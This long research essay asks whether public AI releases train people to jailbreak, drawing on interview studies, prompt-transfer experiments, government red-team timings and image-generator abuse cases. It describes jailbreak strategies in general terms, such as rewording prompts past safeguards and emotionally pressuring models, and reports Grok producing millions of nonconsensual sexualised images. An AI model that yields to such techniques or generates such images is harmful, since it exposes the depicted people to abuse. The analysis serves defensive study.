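Interviewers can ask people what they were doing before they started jailbreaking. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023). They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, students, software engineers, an artist, a security tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Half listed a postgraduate degree.

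Since ChatGPT was at most two months old, nobody in the group had practised on it for long. Yet some had clearly been experimenting with language models before it came out. One described a way around the limits of GPT-3, and another dated a well-known type of attack to early 2022. This fits Jenna Burrell's view of jailbreakers as part of an older tradition. At least some of the best-known early jailbreakers already had the skills, and ChatGPT gave them a new target and a bigger audience. The sample can't be used to estimate how common such people were, because the researchers looked for the most active people.

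Most of the learning that interviewees described was trial and error. One described spending an hour or two in a kind of trance, trying variations on something they had not meant to attempt. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Most kept no organised record of their prompts or the results, although many thought they should. Because this practice is casual and unsystematic, it may improve their skills less than one would expect from the hours they spend.

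They also learned from one another on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One interviewee guessed that the active core was at most a dozen people on Twitter, who built on each other's ideas. This guess and the 28 persistent accounts in the 2023 forum data both suggest a very small group at the centre of a much larger audience.

The interviewees also used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as playing games, learning the vocabulary of a new subject and looking for a sweet potato fries recipe. Inie and colleagues found that there was often no clear line between intended use and attack, and that every interaction gave people experience they could apply to both. If that is right, closing jailbreak forums would remove only part of the training. Millions of people would still learn how a chatbot responds to different wording, though most would never use that knowledge to get past a refusal.

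For the training claim to hold, users' skills must also outlast the model they learned them on. Inie and colleagues report that specific techniques often become outdated sooner than the broader strategies behind them. Several interviewees relied on intuition about what a model would do, which might remain useful after an update blocks a particular prompt. This supports the claim, but it is a judgement based on interviews conducted over two months, and the researchers did not test anyone's intuition on a later model.

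Curiosity and fun were the most common motives. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one interviewee said. Others worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the weaknesses of these systems, and one wanted to prove that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Many enjoyed the attention, and one person's tweet about ChatGPT reached 100,000 people. One interviewee challenged friends and family to make a chatbot break its rules. This is a small but direct example of jailbreaking spreading to people who might not have tried it otherwise.

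A critic had complained that another interviewee was turning jailbreaks into "a new passion" by publicising them, which is a version of the claim that public release trains users in jailbreaking. No one in the study reported any other negative feedback.

None of the 28 interviewees admitted to wanting to cause harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about illegal activity, and they sought out people who discussed their methods openly. The interviews are therefore good evidence about why enthusiasts begin, but poor evidence about whether any of their skill reaches people with worse intentions.

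By 2026, some people had made jailbreaking a job or something close to one. The Greek newspaper To Vima summarised a series of Guardian interviews, including one with David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, California. McCarthy runs a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers who share and discuss techniques. He spends most of his time trying to break models from Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, and calls it a constant obsession. He would probably carry on much as before if any one company's models disappeared, because he could still attack the others.

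People join groups like his for different reasons. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»* ("I see the worst that humanity has produced"), another Greek account of the Guardian's interviews, mentions safety, curiosity, annoyance at companies' filters and, for some members, much darker motives. It does not give the proportions of testers, hobbyists and people who mean harm among the 9,000 members.

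### From hobby to paid testing

Some jailbreakers were already being paid in the winter of 2022–23. A few of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked on company red teams, and another said he wanted somebody to hire him. Skills also passed from amateurs to professionals. One professional said their team had begun with a formal academic method, then started over and copied what Twitter users had been doing for months.

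Valen Tagliabue, one of the HackAPrompt winners who helped write the paper, moved from contests to paid work. To Vima reports that he spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to explore the limits of Claude. He told the Guardian that he did the work mainly to make models safer and less for the money. He reports weaknesses he finds privately to the developer. More recently, he has spent a growing share of his time researching how models arrive at their answers.

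His career shows that a person can move from public contests to work for a developer, but it is less clear where he got his skill. He studied psychology and cognitive science, and according to LiFO he specialises in flattering, confusing and emotionally pressuring a model until it ignores its rules. His education may have given him some of that ability, and the contest may have developed it or only brought it to the attention of people who would pay for it.

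To Vima also reports that 30,000 people tried HackAPrompt within a year, more than ten times the number in the paper. The paper's figure is better documented, and the newspaper may have counted later rounds or people who tried a challenge without entering.

Someone hired to attack a model before its launch gets practice whether or not the model is ever released. Some of the most capable jailbreakers would therefore have gained experience even if only vetted users had access to models, although developers might never have found them without public contests and forums. Paid work also gives skilled people a reason to report jailbreaks instead of publishing or selling them.

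Newspaper profiles are a biased sample, however, because journalists find people who are successful and willing to talk. Someone who failed to get a testing job, or who sells jailbreaks on Telegram, is much less likely to appear, and profiles also miss people who stop. Tagliabue said that he cried the day after one success, having spent hours manipulating something that answered him, and that he had seen other jailbreakers push themselves until they broke down. If many skilled people quit for such reasons, the number of attackers could stay small even while new people keep learning.

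### How to measure training directly

To find out whether practice builds attack skill, researchers would have to follow the same people from one model release to the next and compare them with similar people who had not practised. They could recruit adults who had never attempted a jailbreak and randomly assign them to spend several weeks attacking a public model, using the same model for ordinary tasks, or only reading about published jailbreaks. Random assignment is essential because people who choose to practise are probably more interested, and perhaps more talented.

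Participants would take a test at the start and another after each new release, using a model that none of them had tried. Each person would get a fixed number of attempts, so that nobody could do better just by trying more often. The test would use requests that the model has been trained to refuse but whose answers are harmless. Graders would score the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They would also compare each prompt with published ones, so that nobody got credit for devising a prompt they had copied.

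Suppose that the practising group's success rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent over a year, while the ordinary users' rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, perhaps because the later model is easier to fool. Deliberate practice would then account for only 10 percentage points of the practising group's 30-point gain. Comparing the ordinary users with the group that only read about jailbreaks would help to show how much the ordinary users had learned from using the model. Retesting everyone on an unchanged older model would help to distinguish changes in the people from differences between models.

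To avoid the selection problem in the forum data, the researchers would have to keep testing participants who lost interest. They would also need about 140 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 35 per cent in the share of participants who succeed. That is three times the number of novices or of experts in the 2024 experiment, but far fewer than the 2,800 people who entered HackAPrompt.

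Such a study would involve teaching some participants to jailbreak. A university ethics board approved the 2024 experiment, and participants were warned about the content and could withdraw at any time. A longer study would need stricter precautions because it would be designed to test whether participants left with a lasting skill.

Contest organisers could use their records to compare returning entrants with newcomers on a new model. They would also need to check how the returning entrants did in their first contest, because those entrants may have been better from the start. For example, returning entrants might succeed in 30 per cent of attempts and newcomers in 15 per cent. If the returning entrants had already managed 28 per cent in their first contest, against a model of similar difficulty, practice since then would explain little of their lead.

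Neither design would show how many people take up jailbreaking because of a particular release, since participants would be practising for the researchers or the prizes. But a negative result would seriously weaken the claim that releases train users. If people who had spent months attacking one model did no better on the next than people who had never tried, larger forums and busier contests would be evidence of more attempts and more copying, but not of a lasting gain in skill.

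## Tests of how long shared techniques keep working

Jailbreakers get further ahead of beginners with each release if most of what they have learned still works on the new model, but not if they have to start again each time. Suppose every release teaches a person one unit of skill, and a fraction c of their earlier skill still works on the new model. Over many releases, their skill levels off at 1/(1 − c) units, which is one unit if nothing carries over, two if half does, and ten if nine-tenths does.

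Researchers have mostly tested old prompts, because they can do so without finding the people who wrote them. Such tests measure c for someone who only collects prompts, but not for someone who can write new ones.

### ChatGPT prompts on other models in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested six models with forum jailbreaks they had collected in 2023. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, from malware to legal opinions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them. They asked each question five times with each prompt, and counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

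| Model and developer | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |

People had written these prompts for ChatGPT, yet the best ones succeeded 91 to 97 per cent of the time on the four models from other developers. Dolly's figure means little, because Dolly answered most of the questions without any jailbreak. The average prompt was much less effective than the best, raising the success rate by 27.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 but by fewer than three on PaLM 2.

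The averages combine questions that the models firmly refused with ones they usually answered anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 97 per cent of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak could even cause a refusal on such questions. The questions about illegal activity are a better test. Apart from Dolly, the models answered between 1 and 13 per cent of these when asked directly. The average jailbreak raised that to between 47 and 54 per cent, including for PaLM 2. Even ordinary forum prompts therefore carried over well on the questions that the models were refusing.

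However, all six models came out within about seven months of each other, so these results show that a prompt could work across models from the same period, but not that it would keep working on the next generation.

### The update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues also ran the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5 per cent on the March 2023 version, 67.1 per cent on the June version and 10.3 per cent on the November version. The best prompt's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 47.7 per cent, and 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9 per cent) worked less than a tenth of the time on the November version. At least one of the strongest prompts had been online for more than 240 days. A public technique could therefore work for most of a year and then fail almost at once when the developer acted.

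Yet when the researchers asked the questions without a jailbreak, the November version answered 41.6 per cent, much the same as in March. Adding a famous jailbreak now made an answer less likely. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum came with a blocked prompt. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks.

A safeguard of this kind is vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers used software to make light changes to the prompts, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7 to as much as 85.7 per cent. They report that it usually took fewer than ten tries to improve on a blocked prompt's success rate, but that rate was easy to beat because it averaged only 10.3 per cent. Rewording helped ordinary prompts less. No method raised the average above 38.8 per cent, which is still below the rate for asking directly.

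One update removed most of the value of a collection of prompts, but a user who understood why they had stopped working could restore some of them with very little effort. That user needed to know only that the safeguard reacted to wording, which one person could tell another in a sentence, and software could then revise the prompts automatically. The experiment is good evidence that exact copies stop working after an update, but weaker evidence that people needed real attack skill to replace them.

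Three of the 129 obscure prompts that the researchers drew from the smaller clusters were also still working more than 80 per cent of the time in November, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. Three prompts are too few to support much of a conclusion, but OpenAI may not have seen them. If so, the Discord users who asked others not to repost their prompts had good reason to ask, and tests of public prompts will underestimate how long techniques last for people who keep them private.

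### Forum jailbreaks on the models of 2025

The prompts in *PrompTrend* date from January to May 2025. The researchers used software to search Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and security forums for 127 terms connected with attacks, and a language model then judged whether each post was relevant. This produced 352 candidates, of which the researchers could process 312, and 198 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Discord supplied 85 of these, the 42.9 per cent that the paper describes as first sightings, while Reddit supplied 62, GitHub 36, security forums 15 and X none. "First" here means the first place the software found a prompt. Because it could read only public sources, the prompt may have circulated privately before that.

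The researchers gave each prompt a risk score from 0 to 100 by combining ratings of its potential harm, sophistication and popularity, each with a weight of 0.33. No prompt scored above 47. The researchers suggest that people keep the most serious methods in private or criminal forums. That is plausible, but the scoring would keep a secret method out of the "high risk" category anyway. With top marks for harm and sophistication and none for popularity, it would score 66, one point below the threshold.

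The researchers then tested each prompt, in 71 altered forms, on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0 per cent of the tests produced harmful content. The rate was 2.8 per cent for prompts from Discord, 2.1 for Reddit, 1.7 for security forums and 1.3 for GitHub. The researchers describe these differences as small.

These rates are averages over all the altered forms, and some alterations will have spoiled a prompt that worked, so the low rates do not show that forum jailbreaks had become almost useless. A prompt that succeeds in two of its 71 forms has a success rate of 2.8 per cent, the same as the Discord average, but anyone who has one of those two forms has a working jailbreak. The success rate of each prompt's best form would be a much better measure of what a user could do with it. A further 44.9 per cent of the tests ended in partial or ambiguous answers, so the result also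 depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a success. For both reasons, the fall from 68.5 per cent in 2023 to 2.0 per cent in 2025 does not measure how much safeguards improved.

Some of the paper's numbers also seem inconsistent. The researchers report 199,368 tests and say retries pushed the total above the planned number. But 312 × 71 × 9 is exactly 199,368, which suggests that they tested all 312 prompts, including near-duplicates. Popular prompts with many copies would then have counted several times. They also give success rates of 11.3 per cent for low-risk prompts and 16.9 per cent for moderate-risk ones, which cannot average 2.0 per cent. Those figures come from 22,152 tests, a ninth of the total, so they would make sense if an attack counted as a success whenever it worked on any of the nine models. If that is right, about one altered prompt in seven worked on at least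 one model, which is more worrying for developers than one in fifty.

The paper describes its main figure for carry-over, 16.9 per cent, in two different ways. In one place it is the share of alterations that worked more than 2 per cent of the time on more than one family of models, and in another it is the share of successful prompts that transferred between families. The figure equals 12 out of 71, so the first description is probably right. On that reading, most ways of disguising a prompt did well against at most one company's models, but the figure doesn't measure how many complete jailbreaks carried over.

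The results for individual models are better evidence of carry-over. Anthropic's Claude 4 models came out in late May 2025, so people must have written nearly all the prompts before then. Yet the prompts worked more often on these models (3.7 to 4.1 per cent) than on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.3 per cent). The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 1.9 per cent on GPT-4o to 0.6 per cent on GPT-4.5. A new release doesn't automatically make old prompts obsolete, but the Claude 4 models also gave the most ambiguous answers, so part of their higher rate may come from the grading.

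*PrompTrend* can't show how long any of these prompts kept working, because it reports only one round of tests. The researchers designed the system to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and those retests would be the most useful addition to the study.

### How long experts need

Another way to measure carry-over is to time experienced people on each new model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with leading developers, reported such a comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes on the earlier model, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the later one, because they had to develop a new attack. The institute expects that a novice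 would take far longer, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

This roughly fortyfold increase is the strongest evidence that developers can make public techniques stop working. It may understate how much the safeguards improved, since the institute's team had gained six months of experience before the second test. But it compares only two models, in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's testing, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute also found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models.

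Using attacks from a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a standard test of ability and its resistance to attack. Ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each developer puts into its defences. How long a technique keeps working therefore depends less on the passage of time than on which company's model is being attacked.

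The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system that report covered, and it continued to find them in 2026. Its researchers took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

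The institute's results for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appear in the system card, OpenAI's technical document about the model. According to the summary in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model could carry on long hacking tasks, apparently without any loss of ability. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks and added mitigations before release. These times are for cyber jailbreaks, so they can't be added to the biology series that began with 10 minutes and seven hours.

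FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason may be that it tested the model after launch, when OpenAI had already dealt with the attacks the institute reported. Another may be that it used only public techniques, while the institute's experts could invent their own. If the second reason matters more, the experts' skill was still enough to jailbreak this model even though public techniques no longer worked on it.

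The institute's team has kept succeeding as old techniques failed, which suggests that skill carries over. This doesn't show where the skill came from. A capable security researcher who had never attacked a language model might also have succeeded within seven hours, and the institute has not reported a comparison with such people. Its experts are also paid professionals who work with the developers' agreement, while a hobbyist has to fit the work around a job and risks losing their account.

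### Amateurs and the trained few

As jailbreaking gets harder, amateurs who rely on public techniques can no longer break the best-defended models, but they can still turn to a weaker one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that other leading developers already defend against the techniques that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An old technique therefore remains useful until every developer has blocked it.

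How much amateurs lose then depends on how far the weaker models lag behind. The institute puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay widespread access to a dangerous ability, which is why the institute values them. This delay is useful, but an amateur who is willing to wait a few months doesn't need to learn how to get around those safeguards.

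As the strongest models get harder to jailbreak, the few people who can still do it also become more important. An expert can add little to a forum post when a known weakness works in 10 minutes, but if a jailbreak takes seven hours and a new idea, other people have a reason to wait for the expert's result or pay for it. Seven hours is only a working day, and thousands of people who couldn't have written the jailbreak can then use it.

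The supply of working jailbreaks depends as much on how quickly the developer fixes them as on how many experts find them. If ten people each publish one new universal jailbreak for a model every 30 days, and the developer takes three days to fix each one, then on average one published jailbreak is working at any time. If the discoveries come at random, someone who checks on a given day has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If each fix takes one day instead, the chance falls to about 28 per cent. Training another ten experts would double the average number of working jailbreaks, and so would taking twice as long to fix each one.

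The training claim could therefore matter even if it is true of very few people, provided that they publish their methods. If they keep them private or report them to the developer, their skill doesn't help amateurs. It is also unclear where the next experts would come from. Beginners can still practise on weaker models, where they succeed often enough to learn, but nobody has shown that this prepares them for the strongest models.

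### What automation does to human skill

Software can now carry out part of the search for new attacks, and both the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI have used it to find universal jailbreaks. This makes patience less valuable, because much of what hobbyists described in the interviews of 2022–23 was trial and error, which a program can do continuously. If months with a chatbot mainly teach a person trial and error, public release trains people to do something that software can increasingly do for others. Because beginners can use the same tools, attacks could become more common even if the number of skilled people fell.

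Carry-over is also simpler for software than for people, who may lose interest between releases. A program's owner can run it against a new model on the first day. A tool can also keep an expert's ideas in use, as Gray Swan's Shade does with techniques from the company's contests. For an attacker with such a tool, c could be high even if no person had retained a skill.

People still seem to be better at choosing what to try. In FAR.AI's tests, the experts' attacks were more successful than random ones and much more likely to work across three or more areas of risk at once. OpenAI hired outside specialists to attack GPT-5.6 in creative ways that its automated search might miss, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). Hiring them when it already had a very large automated search shows that OpenAI believed they would add something, but not how much they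 added.

The size of that search favours the defenders. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used Nvidia chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on a single chip. Few attackers have that much computing power, so OpenAI will often find the weaknesses that a smaller search would reveal and can fix them first. The remaining weaknesses are more likely to require an unusual idea to find, which again makes the most skilled people more valuable.

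Automated search also tends to be easy to notice, because a program may make thousands of prohibited requests before one succeeds, and OpenAI monitors patterns of misuse across accounts. A person who needs only twenty attempts is harder to notice. Skill may therefore stay valuable on hosted models even if software can eventually find the same jailbreaks, but this advantage disappears on downloaded models.

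## Case reports from image generators

Image generators make or alter pictures in response to a written request. They are probably easier to learn jailbreaking on than chatbots, because users can see at once whether a picture is what they asked for and, if not, how close they came. A beginner who gets a chatbot to explain a dangerous subject may not know whether the explanation is correct. People who evade the controls on image generators often want sexual or mocking pictures, so these tools also attract users with no particular interest in AI.

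Practising jailbreaks also does more immediate harm with image generators than with chatbots. Someone who gets past a filter on sexual pictures of real people has already made such a picture, while a chatbot user may never act on a dangerous answer.

Most of the evidence comes from case reports. A good case report can prove that people taught each other to evade a filter, which a count of forum posts can only suggest. But it can't show how common this is, because investigators choose cases that have already caused trouble. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced fake images of the singer Taylor Swift after millions of people had seen them. Microsoft investigated a group that had broken into one of Microsoft's own services. Neither company would have noticed a group that tried for a week and gave up.

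### The filter challenge of early 2024

By October 2023, 4chan users were teaching one another to use Bing Image Creator, a free Microsoft tool that ran OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes a guide to making propaganda with the tool, which spread widely on 4chan's politics board. The guide's author showed good and bad examples and recommended pictures that were provocative, funny and easy to understand. The guide taught persuasion, and a reader could follow it without learning anything about filters.

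By January 2024, 4chan users had spent weeks holding daily competitions to find wording that would get past the filters of popular image services and produce sexual images of famous women, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) describes a thread in which organisers told participants to share tips for bypassing filters and wished them luck. Users praised each other's results and asked for the prompts behind them. One complained that a prompt had produced a less explicit picture than intended, which is the kind of clue that a plain refusal does not give.

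This is close to the training described in the claim. The participants had free tools to practise on, a new contest every day and an audience that rewarded success, and they shared their methods.

The first explicit image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January. Such images reached Telegram 11 days later and X a day after that. One of them stayed on X for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024). That figure measures how far the image spread, not how many people could have made one. The group made images of many other actresses, singers and politicians more often than of Swift.

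It is less certain which tool produced the Swift images. The thread encouraged attacks on DALL-E, Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer, a design tool with an image generator. OpenAI said nobody had used its tools to make the images. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reported that a Telegram group had recommended Designer and that its members often shared prompts. But Microsoft said it could not confirm that the images came from Designer, according to IANS's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. Any images made with an unfiltered tool are not evidence of successful evasion, but the thread is still direct evidence that people were attempting it together.

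Microsoft added protections to Designer within days of the press reports, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* reported that some users then complained that the tool was "toast" because it now drew generic faces instead of celebrities'. Like the people who had only Walker's prompt in the winter of 2022–23, they had no way around the controls once the shared method failed. However, Graphika analyst Cristina López G. told reporters that members of the 4chan community saw new restrictions as another obstacle to beat. Both accounts are plausible if a few members invented methods and the rest copied them.

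This is the only one of the three cases with a long follow-up, because Graphika later returned to the same boards. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026) reports that 4chan users made and shared fake intimate images of five female athletes during the Winter Olympics of February 2026. Many participants only posted a request or a photograph, and more skilled users made the images. Mainstream models had become harder to misuse, so users had turned to files that adapt an image model running on a person's own computer, where no company moderates it.

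The community and its purpose had therefore outlasted the tools of 2024. It is less clear whether its skill at jailbreaking had lasted. Wording that gets past a company's filter is useless on a model without one, and adapting a model is a different skill from jailbreaking. Posters on 4chan are also anonymous, so the skilled users of 2026 may have learned in the challenges of 2024 or arrived long afterwards, already skilled. Better safeguards had apparently pushed these people away from the mainstream services, but that did not help the athletes.

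### Storm-2139

Unlike the 4chan users, who gave away their methods for praise, other people have tried to make money from theirs. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139. It had discovered the misuse that July, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

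Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network whose members got into customers' accounts using credentials exposed on public websites. They then bypassed the safeguards and resold access, with detailed instructions for making prohibited images. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the scheme produced thousands of harmful images, many of them fake intimate pictures of celebrities. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and Microsoft had an interest in presenting its opponents as sophisticated.

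This group had to evade both the account checks and the content filters of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft never opened this service to everyone. It set eligibility criteria for customers and let only those it trusted have full control over the filters. The case therefore shows a weakness of vetted access, since a developer can check every customer carefully and still lose control when somebody steals a customer's credentials.

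The case Microsoft describes is weaker evidence that public release trains people. Members of the group could have practised on public versions of DALL-E, but much of what Microsoft describes is ordinary computer crime, such as using stolen credentials and running servers that relay other people's requests. Someone could learn to do that without trying to jailbreak a model.

Microsoft divides the network into creators, who built the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them, and users. It calls all four named defendants primary developers, but its own diagram lists only one of them as a creator, alongside an unnamed American, and the other three as providers, so perhaps only two people wrote the original tools. The number of users is much less certain. Microsoft published an email to its lawyers whose sender claimed that one of the relay services had more than 3,500 users. The sender was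 accusing somebody else, so the figure deserves little trust, but if it is even roughly right, there were far more users than creators.

Even the question of who sold access is disputed. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes a message in which the sender told Microsoft's lawyers that the people Microsoft first sued had sold nothing and that a different group had. The sender pointed to a Discord server that offered access for more than $100. People who fear a lawsuit have good reason to blame others, so neither side's account of the sales is reliable.

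The instructions that came with the product taught customers much less than users learned by exchanging tips on 4chan, because a customer who follows a seller's instructions gets the picture without finding out why the method works. Some customers may not have wanted prohibited pictures at all. Of the seven users listed in the complaint, four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities. The other three evaded controls by getting in without permission, but they did not jailbreak the service, and apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may have only wanted cheap access to an expensive service.

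A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Members then accused one another and published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft presents this reaction as proof that legal action disrupts and deters such networks. The legal action certainly alarmed the members, but their reaction in the first weeks is poor evidence of what the customers did later. The complaint alleges that the defendants' software also worked with several other companies' AI services, so anyone determined to continue could probably have used one of those.

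### Grok in January 2026

The third case involved far more people, and most of them did not have to evade any controls. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, where users could ask it to alter photographs of real people. After xAI introduced an editing feature in late 2025, users could get a sexualised version of someone's photograph with a plain request of a few words, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

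Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in swimwear. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, a fourteenfold rise.

Three groups examined large numbers of these images. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find sexualised images of women and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample and scaled up the result. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, published by the research group AI Forensics, examined an earlier sample, from Christmas Day to the second day of the surge.

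| Estimate | Images posted between | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December and 8 January | 525,000 | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December and 8 or 9 January | 20,000 | About 65 per cent, or 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Bouchaud | 25 December and 1 January | 20,000 | 53 per cent contained people in minimal clothing |

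The two totals differ partly because the Center counted men and children as well as women. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center also counted anyone in swimwear, and it did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether the people shown had consented. Its total could therefore include pictures that people requested of themselves, as Musk did. The Center's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

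The AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. That is far below the Center's total, which works out at about 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative. The estimate covered only the first day of the surge and only the images the company happened to observe.

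None of these estimates is evidence that users had been trained. They count images, and a single account could have requested hundreds. More importantly, the tool's permissive design explains the volume. Grok generated what people asked for, so someone who had never heard of jailbreaking could have contributed as many images as an expert. Before Grok, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Grok posted more than 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though the comparison is loose because videos take more work than pictures.

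X then restricted image creation by Grok's account in two steps. On 8 January it limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The web version was still making sexual images for free, however, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026). On 14 January X said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for the most common type of picture, but still produced some images of people in other close-fitting clothes. The new rule did not apply to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual content in private, as Conger and colleagues reported a week later.

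Users could therefore get round these restrictions by paying, asking for something slightly different, or using another page. None of these takes attack skill, though asking for something slightly different is a very simple form of what the 4chan competitors had practised. The best evidence of teaching comes from Indicator, which cites 404 Media's reporting that Telegram users exchanged tips on getting better results from Grok. Even those tips may have been about making pictures more convincing rather than getting past a block.

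The later fall in public images can't show how many people stopped making them. Researchers could collect only what Grok posted publicly, so they couldn't count anyone who moved to the app. People could also switch to other tools. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of nonconsensual AI images on X extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked his organisation's research into it.

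The episode may still have led some people to learn to evade filters later. Someone who got used to making such pictures in early January had a reason to look for another way when the restrictions came in. xAI could check its records to see whether accounts that used the feature in the first week made more attempts to get past the new limits than similar accounts that had not used it. Until somebody does so, the Grok episode is strong evidence that many people will misuse a tool that lets them, but it shows almost nothing about what they learn from doing it.

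### Shared files in place of skill

The files that 4chan users were exchanging in 2026 let people make pictures of a particular person without having to bypass a filter. Most are LoRAs, small add-ons that change what an existing image model produces. They are named after low-rank adaptation, a way of retraining a model that takes relatively little computing power. Once someone has made a file, anyone who has it can produce as many pictures as they like on their own computer.

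Large public sites have hosted such files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models that their creators had labelled as intended to generate a celebrity. It found more than 34,000, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total. Four-fifths were LoRAs. A subset of users had made many of the models. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 were of identifiable women.

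Each model had been downloaded about 430 times on average. Most of those downloads required no skill in training a model, and none was a jailbreak. The label shows only that a model was meant to depict a real person, so the total does not measure how many sexual images people made. It also does not measure how many people were involved, and it leaves out unlabelled models and files that people shared privately, including any that depict people who are not famous.

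A shared file also lasts longer than a shared prompt, because no company can update a model that is already on somebody's computer. The file may not work with next year's models, but its owner can keep using the old one without learning anything new. Weaker safeguards elsewhere would make little difference to these users, and stronger ones would not give them extra practice.

With commercial services, users no longer need to download a model. Lakatos (2023), in *A Revealing Picture*, identified 34 providers of fake nude images whose websites received more than 24 million visitors in a month. Custom work on niche forums had become an automated business. Patane reports in *Don't Look at This Photograph* that such services have continued to spread and adapt because they make money.

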